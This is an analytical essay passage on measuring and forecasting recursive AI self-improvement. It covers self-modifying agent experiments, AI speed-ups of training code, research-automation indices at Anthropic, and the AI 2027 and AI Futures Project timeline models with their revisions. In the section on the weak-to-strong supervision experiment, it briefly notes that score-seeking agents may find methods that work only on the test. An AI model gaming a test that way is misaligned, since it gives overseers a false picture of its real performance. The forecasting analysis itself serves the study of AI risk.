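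In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent uses a fixed procedure written by people to choose its next improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agents can rewrite. Their metric, imp@50, directly measures the ability to improve. To compute it, they froze an improver, let it produce 50 new agents, and recorded how far the best new agent's test score exceeded the starting agent's.

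The test task was grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original improver had a median imp@50 of 0.0 over five runs. Improvers that had developed while working on two other tasks, reviewing papers and training simulated robots, had a median of 0.630. Moving the improver to the new task without the agent it had developed for the old ones gave 0.620. This is the most direct evidence from these runs that a program got better at improving programs.

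Part of the 0.630 gain came from learning the required answer format, since the starting agents scored zero because they didn't use it. The advantage also nearly vanished in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the improvers could keep rewriting themselves, runs that began with the experienced improvers reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original, and the difference was not statistically significant.

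Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains become harder to make at high scores. That may be right, since a grader designed by people scored only 0.670. If so, this test can't show whether improvement compounds, and they accept that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. To establish it, they would need to measure several generations of improvers on a test with room for higher scores, and find that each generation raised the ability to improve by more than the previous one did.

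### Software that speeds up AI training

The agents in these experiments never retrained the language model they ran on. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving its own underlying model, because it runs on Google's Gemini models and has made them faster to train. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. A language model changes some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

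Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a 23% speed-up of one important calculation in Gemini's training, which cut total training time by 1%. The calculation therefore took only about 5% of the total time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. The paper also reports that a second program, which schedules work in data centers, recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. If software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Tadepalli used, a 1% gain is worth about four days of ordinary progress.

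For an explosion, the time saved would have to produce a better Gemini, and that Gemini would have to find larger savings. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many further uses, including regular work on the design of Google's AI chips, but it gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. With only one figure, we can't tell whether the second saving was easier to find than the first. The 2026 article also covers only the system's most significant results, so we can't tell from it how often the system failed, or whether it failed more often as the easy savings ran out.

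People also did much of the work of choosing goals. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the team tries to identify critical pieces it can speed up (*Meet AlphaEvolve the Google AI that writes its own code*). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper adds that starting from the researchers' own ideas improved the results on some matrix problems. If a run's scores rise while its users are learning to set better goals, some of the improvement is due to the users.

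Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a simpler experiment in March 2026. His program, autoresearch, has a coding agent edit the code that trains a small language model, train the model for five minutes, and keep the edit only if the model's error falls. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

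At 2.5-fold a year, that 11% saving would take about six weeks. But Karpathy's small project had received far less attention than Gemini's training code, so it probably had more easy gains left. The changes added up when he combined them, but that doesn't mean finding one made the next easier to find. The agent also didn't benefit from its own discoveries, because the model it ran on was not the one it was training.

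### A threefold speed-up and a 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the largest figures. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

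The same results look different depending on the vertical axis. The speed-up doubled about every 2.7 months, while the share of running time removed rose from 67% to 98% and can rise little further. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against treating it as the speed-up of real training. It recommends comparing models with one another and with the human result, and progress is striking by that comparison.

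This series compares successive models on one test and doesn't measure a program improving itself. Every model starts with the same slow code rather than the faster code its predecessor produced. Between tests, Anthropic trained new models using more computing, new methods and help from Claude, and the series can't separate their effects. It can show that later models find larger speed-ups, but not that the earlier speed-ups caused them.

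Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, they closed more of the gap per hour than the agents did, but it is unknown how much they would have closed in 800 hours.

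The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Software that searches for a high score on one test may find a method that works only on that test. And because 97% of the gap is already closed, the test has little room to measure improvement in the next generation of agents.

### From single runs to laboratories

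AI can take over a growing share of a company's work without any single program running in a loop. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. The company thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller.

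In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of research automation. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings by its own models, so a change in the models' rating standards could look like a change in automation.

Both the index and the share of code measure the level of automation, not the rate of progress. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole process runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A share of 26% makes it 1.35 times as fast, 50% twice and 90% ten times. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real speedup could be larger than the one calculated from the index. If the share stays at 90%, the pace stays at ten times the old one. Each further doubling requires AI to take over half of the work that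 people still do. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

OpenAI's research-task results raise the same problem. Its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, yet Naam argues that real work is improving far more slowly than benchmarks imply. These can both be true if people have to check the agents' work. Suppose a typical task would take a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. At a 23% success rate, an attempt saves 41 minutes on average but takes an hour to check, so delegation wastes time. At 46%, it saves 83 minutes, a net gain of 23. Doubling the success rate would speed up the work only slightly, although further increases would help more.

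People's remaining work includes deciding what to investigate and judging the quality of the answer. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unproductive direction and had its models propose a next step. A Claude model acting as judge rated the proposal better than the human choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time.

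*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly. Two projects are a small sample, and the researchers may have favoured their own approach. Still, an automatic score can miss this kind of failure, because the agents completed the work and the problem was the quality of the research.

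Measuring the rate of progress doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's capabilities index, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two ways of fitting it. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changes at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends on a jump of about 8 points in two months. The index doesn't show how much of either increase came from automation, which is why METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data.

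### What a run would have to record

In the simple growth equation, A's percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(p − 1). If the growth rate is g₁ when A is at level A₁ and g₂ when it is at A₂, then

p = 1 + log(g₂/g₁)/log(A₂/A₁)

For example, if software efficiency quadruples and its growth rate rises from 5% to 10% a month, p is 1.5, well above the threshold for a finite-time singularity. But if the company also doubled its research computing over the same period, and progress is proportional to computing, the extra computing explains the whole increase in the growth rate, and p is 1. Nobody could tell these two cases apart without a record of the computing.

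The score also has to measure something that can stand for A. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench is not a 2.5-fold rise in research labour, and no one has shown how to convert SWE-bench scores into research labour. A run that measured how much computing each version needs to do the same research would avoid this problem and would have no ceiling at 100%.

The researchers would need to record the hours, computing and human work each round used, along with any change of model, goal or test. They should also publish failed attempts, repeat the whole run, and set aside tasks that never influence which versions are kept. Even then, it takes many rounds to distinguish acceleration from noise.

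In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose similar records for companies, including how researchers spend their time, what computing power is used for, and how research spending is split between people and equipment. They track the extent of automation separately from its effect on progress, and warn that no single measure is enough.

A company could also run the control experiment on a larger scale by giving each generation of its models the same research problem, starting code and computing budget, and measuring how much efficiency each generation adds. Anthropic's training-code test is a small version of this. Estimating p would also require Anthropic to publish what it spent developing each generation and how much of each generation's research went into building the next.

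## Simulating a path to an intelligence explosion

Without such records from AI companies, a forecaster has to use judgment to estimate a date. A simulation makes her assumptions explicit. She writes equations that link computing power, research labour and AI capability, and gives each uncertain input a range of values with probabilities instead of a single number. A computer draws a value for every input, runs the equations forward until AI reaches some milestone, and records the date. After 10,000 runs, she sorts the dates. The 5,000th is the median, and the middle 80% lie between the 1,000th and the 9,000th.

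This interval covers parameter uncertainty if she chose sensible ranges. It covers intrinsic randomness only if the equations include chance events, and structural uncertainty only if different runs use different equations. A million runs would give a steadier median than 10,000, but it would still summarise what she already believed about the inputs.

### Models driven by computing power

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, added the feedback that Cotra had left out of her biological anchors model. Each run starts with a guess at how much training an AI would need to do every cognitive task in the economy, with some tasks needing less. As AI takes over tasks, research on chips and software speeds up and investment rises, so AI takes over the next tasks sooner. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI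 that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

The training requirement largely sets the date, and the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks largely sets the length of takeoff. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective computing (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years before any feedback shortens it. Nobody had measured the training requirement or the gap, so Davidson estimated both by judgment.

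Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding the feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Its author thinks even 2043 now looks late, although self-improvement has barely begun to have an effect. Leaving out the feedback therefore can't be the main reason the original forecast was too late. In 2025 John Crox graded Davidson's model against data for 2020 to 2025, and most of his criticisms also applied to Cotra's report. Davidson had added a better account of the feedback to inputs that were already inaccurate.

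Epoch AI's GATE (2025) is a model of the whole economy that includes a similar loop. One part turns investment into effective computing, a second turns effective computing into a share of tasks that AI can do, and a third calculates output and how much of it people reinvest. GATE's simulated investors foresee the gains from automation, so they spend heavily early on, which brings automation forward. Real investors don't know whether the equations are right, so GATE is better suited to showing what would follow if everyone believed automation was coming than to forecasting when it will come.

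### How much a software explosion could achieve

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought's summary of Eth and Davidson's work, argues that better software could shorten both experiments and training runs, easing the limits of fixed computing power. It doesn't estimate how much progress would follow, but Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to do so in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025).

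The simulation starts when AI can do all AI research. It samples three main inputs: how much faster software progress becomes at that moment (between 2 and 32 times), the returns ratio r (between 0.4 and 3.6), and how far software efficiency can still rise before it reaches its limits (between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude). As software nears those limits, r falls, so every run eventually slows down.

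Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of growing computing power. The 60% is not the probability that r is above 1, because a run that starts at 32 times the old pace can cover several years' worth of progress even while slowing down. One that starts at twice the old pace needs high returns to get as far. The starting speed-up is the hardest of the three to estimate from past data, because no company has yet automated all its research.

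### The AI 2027 forecasts

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. The story is based on two simulations.

The timelines forecast estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of a leading company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon. Each run draws a current horizon, a doubling time, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the shape of the trend, then adjusts for AI speeding up research along the way. The code averages the pace of algorithmic progress and of growth in computing, so tripling algorithmic progress only doubles the overall pace. A second version starts from a benchmark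 of AI research tasks and adds time for each way real work is harder than the benchmark.

The takeoff forecast covers the period after that. It estimates how long human researchers would need for each further step without AI's help, then divides that time by how much AI speeds them up. In a comment on the newsletter Interconnects, a reader who finds the argument plausible puts the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher at perhaps five years of unassisted work. *AI 2027* puts the pace of AI research at 5 times the human-only pace at the start of that step and 25 times at the end. The five years of work would take six months if the multiplier rises steadily on a logarithmic scale as the work proceeds, or one year if it stays at 5. Both the years and the multipliers are the forecasters' estimates of events nobody has observed.

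The team's scenario was faster than its median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario and explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, while the timelines model gave December 2028. He chose a later date to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify.

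### A curve that ends on the same date

The best-known technical criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025). According to a reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerns the faster-than-exponential curve that some runs used for the time horizon. The reply's writer had already distrusted the curve enough to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

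On this curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, n doublings take

10D × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total never exceeds 10D, however large n becomes. This is the simple growth equation again, with p at about 1.15, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. If D is four months, roughly the pace of METR's trend in 2024 and early 2025, that date is 40 months away whatever the horizon is today. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours).

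| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 38 | 25 |
| 0.9 seconds | 19.3 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.9 milliseconds | 29.3 | 117 | 38 |

The first row starts from METR's original 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last row starts from a horizon a million times shorter, which limits the system to tasks that take a person about a thousandth of a second. This change delays the forecast by six and a half years on the exponential, but by only 13 months on the other curve. The second forecast is not really an extrapolation from today's AI, because it hardly depends on what AI can do today.

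Two arguments support some curve of this kind. An AI that could do every task people can would have no finite horizon, so if one is ever built, the horizon must at some point exceed any exponential. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. But neither argument implies that the doubling time is already shrinking, or that it shrinks by 10% with each doubling, and the predicted date depends on both assumptions.

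The other part of the dispute concerned past data. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi traces many of the disagreements to how closely a model's graphs have to match the record, and thinks titotal was too strict in several places. Taken by itself, the 10% curve fits the record reasonably well. Run backward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-2, six years earlier, it gives 9.8 doublings, while METR's long-run rate of one every seven months gives 10.3. Halfway back, the two differ by a little less than a factor of two, about as much as the uncertainty in METR's figure for a single model. But an ordinary exponential also fits the record, and it leads to a very different forecast.

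A year of new data hasn't shown which curve is right either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and about 14 months later Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours, which is four doublings. Four doublings take 13.8 months on the 10% curve and 16 months with a constant four-month doubling time. METR also changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, which could easily account for a difference of two months.

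The forecasters replied that theirs was the least bad model they knew of. They argued that publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and gave others something to improve on, as titotal had done. This defence is partly fair, since *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* was possible only because anyone could read the roughly 300 lines of code. But being the best available model is no evidence that its dates are good. Lifland had released a revised version on 8 June, shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought it dealt with some of the objections and not most of them.

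### One model in place of two

In December 2025 the team merged the two simulations into the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, up to a milestone called the automated coder, at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The third is the intelligence explosion. In all three stages, the growth of effective computing depends on chips, human labour and how much of the research AI has taken over.

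一色's Japanese trade article, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. It attributes the move to later dates to shortages of power, data centers and chips. But AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the delay of three to five years in automating coding mainly to the team's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

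The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* overstated how much the forecasters had changed their views by presenting the new dates as a postponement from 2027. In a post the article quoted, Kokotajlo wrote that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". His own estimate had moved from 2028 to about 2030, and the model's estimate had moved further.

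By April 2026 the forecasts had reversed direction and moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They now put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

### August 2026: from time horizons to uplift

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of the objection to time horizons. They wrote that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that opposing views about the curve's shape lead to very different dates. They added two other ways to set the threshold, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. An uplift of 2 means AI makes a company's programmers twice as fast.

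Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, grows exponentially. For its three inputs, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part due to AI then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The threshold matters less than it did with time horizons. If the threshold for an automated coder is an uplift of 32, the full model's median, the wait grows from 21 months to 25. The current uplift matters more. The wait is 13 months if the current uplift is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 44 months if it is 1.04, the low end of a METR study and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. The estimated arrival date therefore ranges from September 2027 to the spring of 2030, depending on how much AI helps programmers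 now, which a company could measure.

The doubling time comes from weaker evidence. Reported uplift at Anthropic went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. The team corrected this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt it was longer.

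In the full model the doubling time shortens as automation proceeds. Each forecaster chose his own inputs, weighted the three methods, and adjusted the result by hand. Their dates for the automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development, were:

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
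| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval is a little over three years wide and Lifland's is 43 years wide, although they used the same equations. The width of an interval from this model therefore depends more on the inputs a person chooses than on the model itself.

Halstead made substantial adjustments by hand. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that his simulation gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by 2030 and almost 90% by 2035, which he thought too confident and lowered to 60% and 80%. For the time from there to an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, he drew a maximum length for each run from two years, five years, ten years or no limit, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. He also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months, in case the model had left out steps that must happen one after another. The model had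 left out such a step before that update, when the simulated companies could use a new training method without first spending time training a model with it. Correcting this slowed the takeoff.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than agreement among three separate measurements would, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and all three feed the same simulation. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admits it may have leaned toward its existing views without noticing.

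### November 2026: a speed-up the model had nearly ruled out

The next shift came less than three months later, after METR investigated Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted that estimate into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

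All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed development substantially. They defined this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

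They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Filter the AI Futures Model's runs | February 2027 |

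The first four mostly extend a recent trend and leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make them too slow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing those waits would make the sessions up to five times as fast without any improvement in the AI, but the trend can't show how soon a company would be willing to remove them.

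For the last row, the team reused the August simulation but kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. If 4% of 10,000 runs pass, 400 remain. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because this left only runs in which the speed-up grew more slowly.

Filtering is the right way to use new evidence if the model's form is right, but a result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose the team had initially put the chance that the form was wrong at 20%, and that the 1.7-fold speed-up would have had a 30% chance under a better model. Seeing the speed-up would then raise the chance that the form was wrong to 65%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the inputs and the structure but came to no strong conclusion. The filtered date of February 2027 therefore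 comes from the unusual runs of a model that they thought had gone wrong somewhere.

The 1.7 is uncertain too. If AI accounts for 80% of the overall speed-up on a logarithmic scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times becomes 1.2 to 2.4 times for the AI-driven part. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the bottom of METR's range would not have surprised him. The slower gains that Naam finds on real research tasks at OpenAI seem to conflict with METR's estimate. But both could be right, because his figures concern how reliably agents finish tasks at one company, and METR's concern the pace of progress at another.

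### Grading AI 2027 against events

The team has also checked the scenario against real events. Its first estimate, in early 2026, was that events had moved at 65% of the predicted pace. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-center construction. Revenue was at 80% of its predicted value, but uplift, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was at only 17%. According to a reply on the site, revenue later overtook the prediction.

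In August the grade rose to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures the team included and how it averaged them. The team's own revisions, as well as events, could change the grade. The team had dropped predictions about benchmarks and computing power whose dates had passed. It had also lowered its estimate of the uplift at the story's start, which made the uplift measure look worse. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

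Some specific predictions were close. The story has Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones in mid-2026. The team found a gap of about four months on Epoch's index, but thinks the real gap may be larger. Others were wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading companies' security was weaker than in the story. The largest quantitative miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the team had chosen to track.

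The August grade put progress at 75% of the scenario's pace. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The gap reflects a difference in what was measured, not a sudden acceleration. The August grade averaged many measures, while the November figure covers only one, re-estimated from data that outsiders had not seen before. A single grade hides such differences, and a scenario can be right about money and benchmarks while its account of self-improvement is still untested.

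### Learning or instability

Forecasts should change with new evidence, but a consistent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way hers will move. If she expects next month's evidence to bring her date forward, she should bring it forward now. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes this kind of complaint about the November shift. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and he thinks people who waited for METR to confirm it should have changed their dates earlier. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

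The size of a forecaster's revisions is also evidence of whether she is consistent. If a consistent forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, the chance that she will later give it 50% or more is at most one in five, since otherwise her current figure should already be higher. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance by June 2027. In November, his median for the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, was 2027. Revisions that large should be uncommon, though a single one doesn't prove inconsistency.

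In December 2025 the team moved its dates back, mainly because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In November 2026 it moved them forward because that help had turned out larger than the model allowed for. The second shift used far better evidence, which looks like learning. But both shifts corrected the same assumption, in opposite directions, and each moved the date by years. The forecast is therefore also unstable, because a modest change to one poorly measured input changes the result a great deal. Some of the movement happens without new data. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster revised an account of his own medians after rechecking his numbers and said his views weren't very stable on reflection.

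A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow the range of dates. It replied that the range should narrow on average but could easily widen, especially if progress turned out slow, because the remaining probability would then spread over many more years. A change in the width of the range is therefore not a sure sign of either learning or failure.

The simulation is easier to check because it also predicts quantities that people can observe before the explosion. No one can yet tell whether a median of 2027 or 2030 is right, but the August inputs gave a probability for the speed-up in November, and this is how the team learned that something in its model needed changing.

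## Carrying the uncertainty through to the date

In a simulation with many inputs, it is hard to see which uncertainties widen the range of dates. The simple growth equation has so few parts that Li and colleagues, in their October 2026 preprint, could calculate its whole distribution of dates exactly. They reuse the values from Chan and colleagues (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a doubling time of 4.5 months) and present the results as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts of AI development. The basic model assumes that AI does all the research and that neither computing power nor data limits it.

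### From the returns ratio to a date

The growth exponent p exceeds 1 by β(r − 1), which Li and colleagues write as ε. If software efficiency starts out growing at a rate g, it becomes infinite after

1/(ε × g)

A 4.5-month doubling time gives g = ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.154 per month. The table keeps g and β fixed and varies r.

| r | ε | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 | 6 months |
| 1.386 | 0.39 | 17 months |
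| 1.2 | 0.20 | 32 months |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 64 months |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 129 months |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 54 years |
| 1 or less | 0 or less | no date |

The wait until the singularity is about 6.4/(r − 1) months. Lowering r from 2 to 1.95 therefore delays the date by ten days, while lowering it from 1.1 to 1.05 delays it by more than five years. Nobody can measure r to within 0.05. The wait is more than seven years with Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, and seven months with Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models.

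Li and colleagues hold β fixed. Capping λ at 1, as in Jones's equation, while leaving r at 1.386 would lower β and lengthen the wait from 17 to 23 months.

### Three readings of one doubling time

With ε at 0.39, the date is 11.5, 16.7 or 19.0 months away, because the three meanings of "doubling time" imply different starting growth rates. For the earliest date, software would double in 4.5 months if it kept gaining the same absolute amount each month, so growth starts at 22% a month. For the middle date, software would double in 4.5 months at a constant percentage rate, which gives the 0.154 used above. Because growth speeds up, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. For the latest date, the first doubling takes 4.5 months even as growth speeds up, so growth starts at 13.5% a month.

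Chan and colleagues use the last reading in their calculation. The middle one seems to match the evidence better, because researchers estimate the doubling time by fitting a constant percentage rate to several years of progress.

That evidence is itself rough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made the estimate behind the 4.5 months using three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes by the same recipe, so the differences between them show how much capability extra computing adds. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms. The computing needed to reach a given capability fell 4-fold, 5-fold or 20-fold a year, depending on which generation they used. With ε at 0.39, these rates put the singularity 22, 19 or 10 months away. Their full range of estimates runs from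 no improvement, which gives no date, to 50-fold a year, which gives eight months.

Li and colleagues vary r but treat g as known. But the usual estimate of r is proportional to the growth rate of software, so an error in measuring progress can affect both. If software had really improved at half the assumed rate with the same research input, r would fall from 1.386 to 0.69, and the model would give no date rather than one twice as far away. Varying r while holding g fixed therefore probably understates the spread of dates.

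### Random waits between ideas

Even if all these numbers were known exactly, intrinsic randomness would remain, because improvements, which Li and colleagues call ideas, arrive at unpredictable times. Each idea multiplies software efficiency by a fixed factor and shortens the average wait for the next one. If each idea doubles efficiency, the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, which add up to 19 months.

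An actual wait can be much shorter or longer than its average. In the model, waits have the same distribution as the time until a radioactive atom decays, so the chance that an idea arrives tomorrow doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited. The table shows how much the date varies with the size of the ideas. All four rows start from the same growth rate and use ε = 0.39.

| Gain from each idea | Average date | Middle 90% of dates | Chance within a year |
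|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Large ideas make both very early and very late dates more likely. In the last row, the first idea takes 15 months to arrive on average, but if it comes early, efficiency rises tenfold sooner and the remaining waits are much shorter.

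The width of the range therefore depends on the size of an idea, which can't be read directly from any data. Researchers could count a new training method as one idea or as the fifty adjustments that made it work. Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given average date and a given wait for the next idea, the date is most predictable when all ideas are the same size. Real improvements vary in size. In one example that the preprint solves exactly, most ideas are small and a few are very large, and the standard deviation rises from 7 months to about 9 with the same 19-month average as in the twofold row.

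For ideas that double efficiency, the middle 90% of dates always lies between 2.1 and 7.1 current doubling times away, where a current doubling time is the average wait for the next doubling. At 4.5 months per doubling, this gives the range in the table. Once progress has sped up to one doubling a month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months. The range gets narrower in months as the singularity approaches, but its upper end stays 3.3 times as far away as its lower end, because each idea speeds up the process without changing it in any other way.

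Even a forecaster who knew the equation and all its values would therefore have to keep revising her date. While she waits for the next idea, her average date moves one day later each day. When the first idea arrives, the date moves 4.5 months earlier. Revisions of a few months therefore don't mean she made a mistake. But chance variation of this size can't explain the AI Futures Project's revisions, which moved its dates by years.

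Li and colleagues use the range to set a deadline for starting to prepare a response. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months to prepare must be started while the current doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their illustration, the doubling time is already 4.5 months, so a twelve-month response started immediately would have only an 86% chance of being ready in time.

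### When r is uncertain

Random waits alone rarely produce very late dates. If r is known to be 1.386 and each idea doubles efficiency, the chance of waiting more than five years is about 1 in 7,000, but uncertainty about r makes that chance far higher.

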